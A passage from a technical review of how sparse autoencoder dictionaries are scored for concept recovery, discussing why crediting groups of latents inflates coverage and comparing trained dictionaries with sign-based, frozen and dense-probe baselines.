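The strict rule, R(1), allows one latent per concept. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) picks the best single latent for each concept with a logistic probe and uses Coverage@τ as one of its measures of quality. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts, instead tunes the number of latents per concept over a range of values.

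If the same labeled data are used to choose and score the groups, R(k) can't fall as k grows. Every group of at most k latents is also a group of at most k + 1 latents, so a concept that has a passing group at k still has one at k + 1.

This proof does not depend on what the latents mean, so it also holds for a dictionary with random weights or for randomly assigned labels. A rise in R(k) on the data used for matching is therefore not evidence that concepts have split.

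Practical searches don't examine every group, but they behave in much the same way. With a higher limit, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit selects the same latents as before and adds another only if F1 rises. A probe on the top k latents could give a new latent a weight of zero, so adding one can't raise the probe's lowest possible training loss. Its accuracy may still dip slightly, because training minimizes the loss, not the number of errors.

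R(k) also doesn't limit how often a latent can be reused. Klotz and colleagues point out that the bird attributes "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" may share a latent for yellow. Ten latents can form 10 groups of one but 175 groups of up to three, so coverage can keep rising while every concept is credited to the same few latents.

### When a larger group scores worse

The proof requires groups of *at most* k latents. A rule that requires exactly k can lower the score, because extra latents, such as numerals in the mathematics example, add false alarms. The naive unions of Klotz and colleagues, which had to use all k latents, scored steadily worse as k grew. A probe is less affected because it can give a useless latent almost no weight.

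The proof also fails when scoring uses new data. Suppose a concept is present on 100 of 10,000 inputs, and a group fires on 80 of them and on 20 other inputs, for an F1 of 0.80. An unrelated latent fires on three inputs, and by luck two of them are among the 20 positives that the group misses. Adding this latent raises the F1 to 0.808. On a fresh sample of 10,000 inputs, the latent again fires about three times, almost certainly on negatives. If the original group does as well as before, adding the latent now lowers the F1 from 0.80 to 0.788. With a threshold of 0.8, raising k to allow the extra latent makes a concept that had passed fail.

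If 16,384 unrelated latents each fire on three random inputs, there is about a 17% chance that at least one of them fires on two of the 20 missed positives.

### Real parts and a larger search

R(k) rises partly because a larger k lets the group combine latents for real parts of a concept, such as algebra and geometry. It also rises because the search has more groups to choose from, and some of them fit the labels by chance. Scoring on new data separates these causes fairly well, since only the gains from real parts persist on new inputs.

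Testing on new data doesn't rule out latents that reliably occur with a concept but aren't part of it. For example, a tennis latent would help to detect "sports ball" in any similar collection of photographs. A larger search also finds more latents like this.

The number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 1.3 × 10⁸ pairs, 7.3 × 10¹¹ groups of three and 9.8 × 10¹⁸ groups of five. For comparison, there are only about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ ways to label exactly half of 60 inputs as positive.

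To see how much luck this allows, suppose that the labels have nothing to do with the latents and that any given group passes with probability at most q. The chance that at least one of N groups passes is then at most

N × q

Mathematicians call this the *union bound*, though the name has nothing to do with unions of latents. If the labels are fair coin tosses, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent outcomes, supplies a value for q. A fixed union agrees with n such labels on a share of at least 1/2 + ε with probability at most e^(−2nε²). Setting N × q to 1% and solving gives

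ε = √( ln(100N) / 2n )

The table shows the resulting accuracy, 1/2 + ε, for a dictionary of 16,384 latents. The probability that at least one union reaches this accuracy by luck is at most 1%.

| Labeled inputs | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 4,000 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

With 100 labeled inputs, the bound can't rule out that a group of five reaches almost perfect accuracy by luck. With 4,000, the number of training texts per task in the benchmark of Karvonen and colleagues, luck has little effect at any sensible threshold. The number of possible groups is huge, but its effect is limited because only its logarithm enters the formula. These figures apply to unions, which have no weights to fit once the latents are chosen. A probe also fits weights to the labels, so it needs a different bound.

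Rare concepts are more likely to be matched by chance, because even a large data set may contain only a handful of positives. Suppose each of the 16,384 latents fires on a single random input out of 10,000, and a concept has five positives. No single latent can have an F1 above 0.33. But a group of five can match the labels perfectly if every positive has a latent that fires on it. This happens about a third of the time, even when the labels are meaningless.

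A search can also return a group for a rare concept that the dictionary hasn't learned. Klotz and colleagues give the example of purple underparts, which very few birds in their photographs have. None of the four photographs that most strongly activated the matched group showed purple underparts. Klotz and colleagues think the autoencoder saw too few examples to learn a latent for them.

The union bound is loose because it adds up the groups' chances as if no two groups ever passed together, when groups that share members often do. Suppose latents A and B have a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching some random labels well. If they do, almost any third latent that seldom fires can join them without making the match much worse. There are 16,382 groups of three that contain both A and B, and the bound adds 0.001 for each, giving a total above 16. That is useless as a limit on a probability, even though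 the true chance that at least one of these groups passes may be barely above 0.001. Near-duplicate latents also loosen the bound, because swapping one for the other hardly changes a group.

The accuracies in the table are therefore upper limits, and the accuracy reached by luck will usually be lower. A greedy search for up to five latents also makes at most 81,920 comparisons, a tiny fraction of the possible groups. But we can't use 81,920 as N, because the search uses the labels to find promising groups. Klotz and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the effect of luck with untrained dictionaries.

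### False alarms add up

Even when every member of a group is a real detector of the concept, each brings its own false alarms. If k latents each misfire independently on a share e of the negative inputs, their union misfires on a share

u = 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

For small e, this is close to k × e. Ten latents that each misfire independently on 0.1% of negatives give a union that misfires on about 1%. Independence is nearly the worst case. The union's rate would be exactly 1% if no two latents ever misfired on the same input, and 0.1% if all ten always misfired together.

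What this means for precision depends on how common the concept is. If it is present on a share π of inputs and the group has example recall r, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)u)

A concept present on 0.1% of inputs, close to the share of Arabic tokens in Bricken and colleagues' data, has 1,000 positives among a million inputs. If the group of ten has a recall of 0.9, it detects 900 of them but also produces about 9,950 false positives, so its precision is about 8%.

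Whether grouping causes the low precision depends on how the positives are spread across the latents. If each of the ten catches a separate 9% of the positives, each has a precision of about 8% alone, and grouping them raises recall without lowering precision. If one latent catches 80% of the positives and the other nine together add only another 10%, grouping lowers precision from 44% to 8%.

A score that doesn't account for how common the concept is won't show this loss. Researchers often test a detector on equal numbers of positive and negative inputs, which makes scores easier to compare between concepts. *SPARC* (2025), for example, starts with 112,699 labeled images and, for each concept, randomly selects as many negatives as there are positives. It then draws the training, validation and test sets from this balanced pool.

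A concept present on 0.1% of these images would have about 113 positives. With 15% of the pool set aside for testing, the test set would contain about 17 negatives. A group that misfires on 1% of negatives would have an 84% chance of raising no false alarm at all on 17 of them. (*SPARC* tests single latents, but a group would get the same easy treatment.)

The next table compares the latent that catches 80% of the positives with the whole group of ten, on a balanced test set and at the concept's natural frequency of 0.1%.

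| | Single latent | Group of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Example recall | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Misfires on negatives | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Accuracy, balanced | 0.900 | 0.945 |
| F1, balanced | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Precision, natural frequency | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| F1, natural frequency | 0.57 | 0.15 |

On balanced data the group looks better by both measures, but at the natural frequency it is much worse. Balancing can therefore affect which latents the group includes as well as the final score. A search that maximizes F1 at the natural frequency would leave out most or all of the nine extra latents, while the same search on balanced data would tend to keep them.

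Average precision is more informative than accuracy at the natural frequency, because a detector that never fires would be right 99.9% of the time. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* computes average precision by ranking all validation patches by their probe score and treating every patch outside the class as a negative. False alarms then count in proportion to how often they occur in the data.

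### A test with known features

In a real language model, nobody knows which features a dictionary should contain, so it is hard to tell how much of a rise in R(k) is genuine. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Each feature has a direction in a 768-dimensional space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of its active features, scaled by their strengths, plus a fixed offset. About 34 features are active at a time, and some features are active far more often than others.

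The features also depend on one another, as real concepts do. Of these features, 10,880 form 128 trees, in which a child can be active only when its parent is, and only one child of each parent can be active at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training dictionaries of only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries trained on real models presumably have fewer latents than the models have features.

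Their main measure of true quality is the *mean correlation coefficient*. It pairs each decoder direction with a different feature so that total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the absolute cosine similarity over the pairs. A perfect dictionary scores 1. Because the pairing is one to one, a dictionary that splits a feature among several latents scores lower, even if those latents work well as a group.

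In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used these data to check whether common benchmark scores agree with true quality. He trained 35 dictionaries, with five designs at seven sparsity levels, and tested k-sparse probes on 92 yes-or-no tasks. In some tasks, the probe had to detect whether a single feature was active. Others combined two or three features with AND or OR, because a human concept such as "the letter L" may correspond to "capital L or lower-case L" in the model.

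Chanin assumed that a dictionary of 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent features and lacks the rest. The table gives the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the mean correlation coefficient across the 35 dictionaries. A value of 1 would mean that the dictionaries rank in the same order on both measures.

| What the probe detects | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
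| One feature the dictionary should have | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| A combination of such features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| A combination of present and absent features | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| One absent feature | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| A combination of absent features | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |

The second row is the best evidence in the audit for crediting groups. For concepts built from several features, a probe with 16 latents ranks the dictionaries much more accurately than a probe with one. This makes sense because even a perfect dictionary has no single latent for "feature 12 or feature 123".

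Joining the parts can't be the whole explanation. The combinations contain at most three features, so four latents should be enough, yet the correlation rises from 0.68 to 0.87 between k = 4 and k = 16. The additional latents may compensate for features that the dictionary learned imperfectly, or the four highest-ranked latents may often leave out one of the parts.

For single features, k = 16 is too large to distinguish better dictionaries from worse ones. Average accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every dictionary, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. If the average error is below 0.01, fewer than one feature in ten can have an error of 0.1 or more, so with an accuracy threshold of 0.9, R(16) would be above 0.9 for nearly all of these dictionaries.

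The probes' test sets were balanced, which helps to explain such high scores. An accuracy of 0.99 on balanced data is compatible with false positives on 1% of negatives, and for a feature active on 0.1% of inputs, precision would then be about 9%. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored single latents at the features' natural frequencies, the best design reached an average F1 of only about 0.88, while dense probes trained on the same activations averaged 0.974. Those probes had an accuracy of 0.9998, but accuracy is not very informative here, since a probe that always predicted "absent" would be right about 99.8% of the time for an average feature.

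A high rank correlation doesn't show that the measured level of coverage is accurate. If a larger k inflated every dictionary's score by the same amount, the ranking and the correlation would not change.

The same caution applies to absent features. The correlations for single absent features are weak, so better dictionaries have little advantage in detecting them, but the probes could still detect them well in every dictionary. Chanin plots the probes' accuracies on these features for each k but doesn't give the values in the text or tables.

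The structure of the data suggests that the accuracies could be high for many absent features. Of the 12,288 features that the dictionaries should lack, 6,784 are at the lowest level of a tree and have a parent among the 4,096 frequent ones. A latent that perfectly tracks the parent also fires whenever the child is active. Suppose the parent is active on 0.8% of inputs and the child on 0.1%. The parent's latent then has perfect example recall for the child and misfires on only 0.7% of negatives, so its balanced accuracy is above 0.99, although its precision is 12.5%. A balanced test could therefore credit a dictionary with a feature it lacks even at k = 1, and a larger k would create more opportunities for this error.

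One of Chanin's variations also suggests this. When he made features active 1.5 times as often, the correlation between a dictionary's true quality and the accuracy of 16-latent probes on single absent features rose from 0.23 to 0.73. Both correlations include deliberately degraded dictionaries and a perfect one. Chanin explains that probes can detect absent features through correlated latents if the features are active often enough. This variation used only nine dictionaries and one set of tasks, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

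The artificial data may also be easier to work with than a real model, since every feature is a single direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they depend on each other. The exact correlations may not carry over to real models.

### Group size and real dictionaries

On real models, accuracy rises with k even on test data. Chanin ran two probing tests on four public dictionaries, each with five random seeds. The first test, from Karvonen and colleagues, uses five datasets, and the second is a later variant with 113 tasks. The table gives average accuracy.

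| Model and width | Five datasets: k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | 113 tasks: k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 | 0.756 | 0.804 | 0.871 | 0.763 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 | 0.722 | 0.773 | 0.852 | 0.763 | 0.780 | 0.800 |
| GPT-2 Small, 32,000 | 0.700 | 0.776 | 0.822 | 0.690 | 0.704 | 0.724 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 | 0.782 | 0.825 | 0.869 | 0.742 | 0.758 | 0.785 |

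Going from one latent to five raises average accuracy by 0.09 to 0.13 on the five datasets but by only 0.03 to 0.04 on the 113 tasks, so the benefit of a larger group depends a lot on the choice of concepts. Some of the gain on the five datasets may come from identifying classes by elimination. The averages don't show how many concepts would cross a given threshold.

The choice of k affects how the two Gemma dictionaries compare. On the five datasets, the wider dictionary is 0.034 behind at k = 1 but only 0.019 behind at k = 5, as one would expect if it splits concepts more. On the 113 tasks, however, the two are equal at k = 1 and the wider one falls slightly behind at k = 5, so splitting alone can't explain both results.

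The choice of k can change which dictionary seems best. Chanin compared four Matryoshka dictionaries that differed in a single training setting and found a correlation of −0.4 between their rankings at k = 1 and k = 10. With only four dictionaries, two random rankings have a correlation of −0.4 or lower 37.5% of the time, so this disagreement is too weak to show that a larger k tends to reverse the order.

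Random variation in training is a likely reason for the disagreement. Chanin trained each of the four variants three times, and a different variant scored best each time in the one-latent test on the five datasets.

Larger groups also made it harder to tell quite different dictionaries apart. For four dictionaries of two designs and two sparsity levels, Chanin divided the spread of scores between dictionaries by the fluctuation of each one's score during training. On the five datasets, this ratio fell from 4.2 at k = 1 to 2.8 at k = 10. However, larger groups can make the score more repeatable. For the wider Gemma dictionary, the standard deviation between seeds fell from 0.009 at k = 1 to 0.003 at k = 5.

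## When the group works as a trained probe

A group of latents can detect a concept either because the dictionary has separated that concept from others or because the researcher has used labels to learn how to combine latents that have little to do with it. The labels have little influence when the group contains only one latent. When it contains thousands, the group is an ordinary trained classifier and could detect the concept even if the dictionary divided the activations in a useless way.

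### What the labels determine

Suppose that a linear classifier with weights v detects a concept from the reconstruction â. By the decoder equation,

v·â = v·b + f₁(v·d₁) + f₂(v·d₂) + … + fₘ(v·dₘ)

A probe on all the latents that gives latent i the weight v·dᵢ therefore makes exactly the same predictions. This holds for any set of decoder directions, as long as the concept is linearly readable from the reconstruction. A high score at k = m shows that the reconstruction preserved the concept, but gives almost no information about how the concept is distributed across the latents.

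For example, one could build a dictionary with two latents for each coordinate of the activation vector. One latent equals the coordinate when it is positive, and the other equals its absolute value when it is negative. This dictionary reconstructs every activation perfectly, so a probe on all its latents can match any dense probe. But its latents are the model's own coordinates, which sparse autoencoders were supposed to improve on.

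A probe on all latents can also fit noise. With 16,384 weights and 4,000 training texts, some choice of weights will usually reproduce any labels on those texts, even random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) stops its probing tests at k = 50 and calls a fit on the whole dictionary "degenerate" at such widths. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports a probe on the whole dictionary, but only to check that better reconstruction has not reduced probe accuracy. It does not use the result to make claims about interpretability.

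At the other extreme, a researcher may use one latent as it is and count it as firing whenever its activation is above zero. The labels then determine only which latent to use. Picking one of 16,384 latents takes 14 bits of information, picking five takes 63, and picking 50 takes about 490. A probe also needs weights and a threshold, which take more bits. The labels of 1,000 inputs, half of them positive, contain about 1,000 bits, so the choice of one latent can encode little of that information.

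*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) uses a similar idea to score probes by how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations, rather than by accuracy alone. If two probes are equally accurate, the one that needs more fitting gets a worse score.

### One latent per word

A dictionary could have 50,000 latents that each fire on one word and nothing else. If groups can be any size, this dictionary "contains" every concept that can be defined as a list of words, such as kitchen utensils, words with a double letter, or any 1,000 words chosen at random. In each case, the right union of latents has an F1 of 1, but the researcher took the whole list from the labels, and nothing in the dictionary indicates which words belong together.

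Testing on words that don't occur in the training passages exposes the problem, because a union of single-word latents chosen to match the training words fires on no other words. New passages alone aren't enough, since most of their words also occur in the training passages. Chanin and colleagues put different tokens in the training and test sets of their first-letter study, so a dictionary with one latent per word would have failed that test.

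A limit on k also helps, but less than one might expect, because a few words in any list account for much of its use. Suppose a concept covers 1,000 words, and the nth most common word occurs 1/n times as often as the most common one. The most common word then accounts for 13% of the concept's occurrences, and the top five for 31%. A union of 32 latents, one for each of the 32 most common words, reaches an F1 of 0.70 while covering only 3% of the words.

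Whole documents are even easier to classify. An article that contains "quarterback" or "innings" is probably about sport, so a few latents for such words can identify many sports articles even if the dictionary has no latent for sport.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied the same problem in probes that read whole activation vectors. They asked whether a probe finds parts of speech in a language model or learns them from the labels. Their *control task* gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can do well only by memorizing which tag goes with which word. They define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

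They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 part-of-speech tags. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real tags and 71.2% accurate on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the network could have memorized far more of its answers. Restricting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10, which leaves it less freedom, lowered its accuracy on the random tags to 64.0% and on the real tags only to 97.0%.

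The test carries over to groups of latents. The researcher gives every word a random yes-or-no label, with positives about as common as in the real concept, and repeats the whole matching procedure, including the choice of latents. For each group size,

selectivity(k) = score on the real labels − score on the control labels

with the same limit k for both. The control words should also be about as frequent as the concept's own words. Otherwise a concept that consists mostly of one very common word would look selective just because its control is spread over many rare words.

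In the dictionary with one latent per word, the real and control scores are equal at every k, so selectivity is zero. If we add a latent that detects the 1,000-word concept with an F1 of 0.90, the real score at k = 1 is 0.90 and the control score is 0.24, the F1 of the most common control word, so selectivity is 0.66. At k = 1,000, both scores are 1, so selectivity is zero again even though the new latent is still in the dictionary.

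The random labels have to be assigned by a property that recurs in the test data. If every input got its own random label, nothing could predict the labels of new inputs, and the control score would stay at chance for every k. For concepts that belong to whole documents, the property might be the author or the publication. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on a model's internal states at different positions in a chain of reasoning. The outcome they predict is more common at earlier positions, so one of the paper's controls gives all states at a position the same random label.

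Other researchers dispute what control tasks measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a prompt-based probing method, which reaches 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech tags. That accuracy would make the method the least selective in the comparison, although a separate test in the paper suggests the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can supply the answers to a control task, since the representation may also contain information the task needs.

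A union of word latents, for example, has no weights in which to memorize anything, yet it can match random labels perfectly because the dictionary identifies every word. But this objection does not justify crediting the group with a concept, because the labels still determined which words the group includes, wherever the word identities came from.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike natural language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorization. Low selectivity alone therefore does not show that a probe memorized the real concept. No union of word latents could separate the noun "love" from the verb, so a group that separates them must use context, even if a group of the same size also does well on the control task.

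### A dictionary read from the model's weights

Nalagatla and colleagues built something close to a dictionary of word latents and compared it with a trained sparse autoencoder. They used the unembedding matrix of Gemma 3-4B, an open Google model. This matrix has one row per token and converts the model's final activation into a score for every possible next token. They kept only the sign of each entry and searched for sets of tokens whose rows share signs on many coordinates. For example, a search starting from "France" separates names for the French capital, such as "Paris" and the Italian "Parigi", from a set of other countries, such as "Spain" and "Italy".

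Each set becomes one entry of the dictionary. An entry's activation is the share of its coordinates that have the expected sign in the model's current activation vector. Merging reduced the entries to 16,000, to roughly match the trained autoencoder's 16,384 latents. Building this dictionary required no training, no text and no run of the model.

They then ran k-sparse probes on both dictionaries, using four of the benchmark's datasets: news topics, encyclopedia categories, languages and professions. The table gives average accuracy over three random seeds, with activations from layer 25.

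| k | Trained SAE | Sign dictionary | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.837 | −0.054 | ±0.028 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.880 | −0.041 | ±0.019 |
| 5 | 0.940 | 0.921 | −0.020 | ±0.008 |
| 10 | 0.947 | 0.936 | −0.011 | ±0.005 |
| 20 | 0.949 | 0.945 | −0.004 | ±0.003 |
| 50 | 0.944 | 0.946 | +0.002 | ±0.006 |

The trained dictionary has a clear lead at k = 1 but none at k = 50. Nalagatla and colleagues explain that their entries detect types of token. No single entry represents a sports article, so the probe has to add up many entries to recognize one. This is expected of a dictionary of word latents, and with 50 entries the probe adds them up well enough to hide the trained dictionary's advantage.

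They repeated the comparison at three other layers, using a separately trained autoencoder for each layer but the same sign dictionary for all of them. The table shows the sign dictionary's accuracy minus the autoencoder's. An asterisk marks a difference whose 95% interval includes zero.

| Layer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.032* | −0.038 | −0.069 | −0.072 | −0.056 | −0.032 |
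| 19 | −0.002* | −0.012* | −0.024 | −0.015 | −0.008 | −0.001* |
| 25 | −0.054 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.011 | −0.004 | +0.002* |
| 32 | −0.073 | −0.041 | −0.026 | −0.012 | −0.008 | +0.003* |

Layer 5 is the exception. The gap there widens up to k = 10 and is still 0.032 at k = 50, so a larger group doesn't make every dictionary equally good, at least up to that size. Nalagatla and colleagues expect the dictionary taken from the model's output weights to fit the earliest layers worst. Layer 19 differs in the other direction, since the two dictionaries are already level at k = 1 (0.795 and 0.797).

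Even the gap at k = 1 has more than one cause. The signs depend on which average activation one subtracts first, and the scores above use an average over single tokens. In a test on two datasets, switching to an average over running text reduced the gap from 0.059 to 0.018. Much of the gap on those datasets therefore came from calibration rather than from how the dictionary divides concepts.

The sign dictionary relies on output weights that the model learned in training, so it is not a random baseline. Nalagatla and colleagues looked for 175 concepts in the signs of trained models and found nearly all of them. When the same models had random weights, they found none in two models and 11 in a third. The autoencoder's tie with the sign dictionary at k = 50 is therefore not a tie with noise, but it does show that 50 entries can classify these documents about as well without training a dictionary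 on activations.

Two probes can also reach similar accuracy in different ways. In Hewitt and Liang's study, a linear probe on ELMo's second layer had an accuracy of 96.6%, and one on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors had 96.3%. But their selectivities were 31.4 and 20.6, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network depended more on recognizing individual words. A control task at k = 50 could test whether the sign dictionary and the autoencoder differ in a similar way.

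Another comparison in the paper shows how easily a group can be mistaken for a single unit. Nalagatla and colleagues tested 153 concepts on single tokens and measured *AUC*, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive above a random negative. Their "sign feature" averaged 0.990, and the best single latent of the autoencoder averaged 0.971. They describe the sign feature as needing no training, but they used labeled tokens to choose its coordinates and the expected sign of each. A typical sign feature has 41 coordinates, so the comparison is between a group of 41 and a single latent. They did not report a probe on several latents because most concepts had only about nine positives to fit it on, and the probe's accuracy varied erratically between 0.82 and 0.97 as k changed.

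### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used baselines with more randomness. They trained autoencoders as usual, except that some weights kept their random starting values. In the *frozen decoder* version, the decoder directions stay random and the encoder learns. In the *soft-frozen decoder* version, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at least 0.8. In the *frozen encoder* version, the encoder directions stay random, and training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

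They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on the probing tasks of Karvonen and colleagues. The dictionaries had 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B, with about 160 active at a time. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs. "Best frozen" is the highest score among five frozen variants, which differ in what is frozen and how the random directions were drawn. The frozen encoder, with directions drawn uniformly at random, has its own column.

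| Model, layer and design | k = 1: trained | Best frozen | Frozen encoder | k = 5: trained | Best frozen | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 12, BatchTopK | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.638 | 0.849 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Gemma, 12, JumpReLU | 0.704 | 0.702 | 0.635 | 0.843 | 0.790 | 0.747 |
| Gemma, 19, BatchTopK | 0.806 | 0.758 | 0.722 | 0.900 | 0.829 | 0.812 |
| Gemma, 19, JumpReLU | 0.813 | 0.736 | 0.701 | 0.900 | 0.858 | 0.795 |
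| Llama, 16, BatchTopK | 0.766 | 0.752 | 0.713 | 0.874 | 0.848 | 0.798 |
| Llama, 16, JumpReLU | 0.798 | 0.768 | 0.682 | 0.882 | 0.842 | 0.766 |

The fully trained dictionaries score 0.002 to 0.077 higher than the best frozen ones at k = 1 and 0.026 to 0.071 higher at k = 5. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good probing scores do not show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. They also consider whether autoencoders learn features collectively, in groups of latents, and see the results at k = 5 as evidence against this because the relative gaps there are only 3.0% to 7.9%.

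That conclusion seems too strong. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, so the relative gaps should be computed on the accuracy above 0.5. Computed this way, the best frozen dictionaries fall short by 7% to 18% at k = 5. Taking the best of five variants also favors the baselines a little. And the absolute gap is larger at k = 5 than at k = 1 in five of the six rows, whereas we would expect it to shrink if a larger group simply made up for a bad dictionary. The gaps are modest, but they fit the view that training improves groups at least as much as single latents.

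The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline here because a probe uses only the encoder's activations, which the decoder affects only through training. A dictionary with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, so its latents may have learned to respond to concepts. Full training adds 0.053 to 0.116 over frozen encoders at k = 1 and 0.076 to 0.118 at k = 5.

Frozen encoders still score far above 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any concept by chance. But they tested the probes on new texts, so chance fits to the labels can't explain the scores. More likely, the concept is present in the real activations that a random latent receives, and the latent's output keeps a little of it. Among 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to a given concept's direction has a cosine similarity of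 only about 0.09 with it. That can be enough for a property such as language, which probably affects much of the activation. So a probe can get a real signal from latents that no one would say represent the concept.

### Sparse probes against dense probes

If a large group of latents is really a trained classifier, we can measure how well it classifies. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on latents with probes on the whole activation vector in 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognizing the phrase "living room" to predicting whether a headline appeared on a front page. They used Gemma-2-9B and dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. They chose k = 16 latents per probe to keep the probes interpretable and k = 128 for performance.

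To imitate how a practitioner would choose a probe, the researchers fitted several kinds for each task and kept the one that did best on validation data. The candidates always included five methods that read the activations directly, such as logistic regression and small neural networks. When the researchers added probes on latents to the candidates, the procedure chose one of them for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Probes on latents also showed no clear advantage when training data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong. In a direct comparison, they beat the other methods on only 2.2% of the datasets.

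These probes use only the last token of each text. Taking each latent's maximum activation over all tokens raised the win rate to 19.6% on a sample of 60 datasets. The rate fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues also let the competing probes use all tokens.

A dense probe is thus usually the better detector, so accuracy is rarely a reason to use a group of 128 latents. The remaining reason would be that people can read descriptions of the latents, but 128 descriptions are a lot to read, and many may be irrelevant.

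Even a group of eight can contain irrelevant latents. For the "living room" task, Kantamneni and colleagues took the eight latents with the largest difference in class means and had a language model describe them. One responds to living rooms and parlors and separates the classes almost perfectly by itself. Another, described as responding to technical terms from computing and engineering, has an AUC of 0.92. A third responds to numbers and dates and has an AUC of 0.75. A probe may use all of them, but the dictionary has not split "living room" into parlors, engineering and dates.

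Such latents can make the group perform worse when the data change. On French translations of the sentences, cutting the group from eight latents to the most relevant one raised the AUC by 0.024. The gain was small because the living-room latent doesn't fire on the French phrase.

Kantamneni and colleagues also plotted AUC for group sizes (k) from 1 to 512. It jumped sharply on some tasks but rose fairly smoothly on most. If a concept has split into a few clean parts, AUC should jump a few times and then level off. A long smooth rise looks more like the result of a classifier combining weak evidence from many latents, although a concept split into hundreds of small parts could produce the same curve.

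Restricting k to 1 doesn't guarantee a meaningful match. In a task of distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from human writing, one latent has an AUC of 0.82 but fires mainly on periods and other punctuation. The machine-written texts in that dataset end in a period more often than the human ones. Using the labels only to choose a latent was enough to select one that has nothing to do with authorship.

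### The case for small groups

K-sparse probing is still useful. *AdaptiveK* (2025) gives the usual rationale that if an autoencoder has organized its information well, a few latents should be enough for a classification task. A small group shows how much of the information that a dense probe finds in the activations has been concentrated by the dictionary in a few latents. The group has to be small enough for concentration to matter, and its score has to be compared with the scores of groups of the same size from elsewhere.

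The comparison groups must use the labels in the same way as the group being tested. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes probes on 1, 20 and 100 latents selected with the labels, and a baseline of 20 active latents chosen at random. If the selected latents beat random ones from the same dictionary, that may show only that selection works. A stricter baseline applies the same selection to the model's neurons or to a dictionary with random encoder directions.

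Several results pass this stricter test. In the benchmark of Karvonen and colleagues, every autoencoder did much better than probes on the same number of raw coordinates of the activation vector. The frozen encoders of Korznikov and colleagues did worse than the trained ones in all six comparisons, at both group sizes. On bird photographs and everyday scenes, groups of up to three latents still outperformed single latents after Klotz and colleagues subtracted the scores of untrained dictionaries.

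Comparison with the sign dictionary allows concentration to be measured by counting latents. At layer 25, two latents of the trained autoencoder and five entries of the sign dictionary both reached an accuracy of 0.921, so the autoencoder held the same usable information in fewer than half as many units. At k = 50, this advantage no longer affects the score.

Nalagatla and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed information instead of reading it. They deleted the latents most associated with a class from the activations, then measured how much more accuracy that class's probe lost than the probes for other classes. They scaled the edits so that both dictionaries removed the same fraction of the activation. Deleting one autoencoder latent produced a difference of 0.016, while deleting one sign dictionary entry produced none. With 50 deletions, the difference was 0.044 for the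 sign dictionary and 0.027 for the autoencoder. These effects are small, but here too the autoencoder's advantage is in its first few latents.

An average advantage doesn't justify credit for every concept. In the probing comparison at layer 25, the trained autoencoder's lead was largest for identifying languages with one or two latents, and its score on that task was almost perfect from k = 2. For professions, the two dictionaries were indistinguishable at every k. The trained dictionary therefore concentrates information about languages in a way the sign dictionary doesn't, but a good score for "nurse" or "lawyer" is no evidence that the same autoencoder provides anything beyond the output weights.

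## Rules for crediting a group

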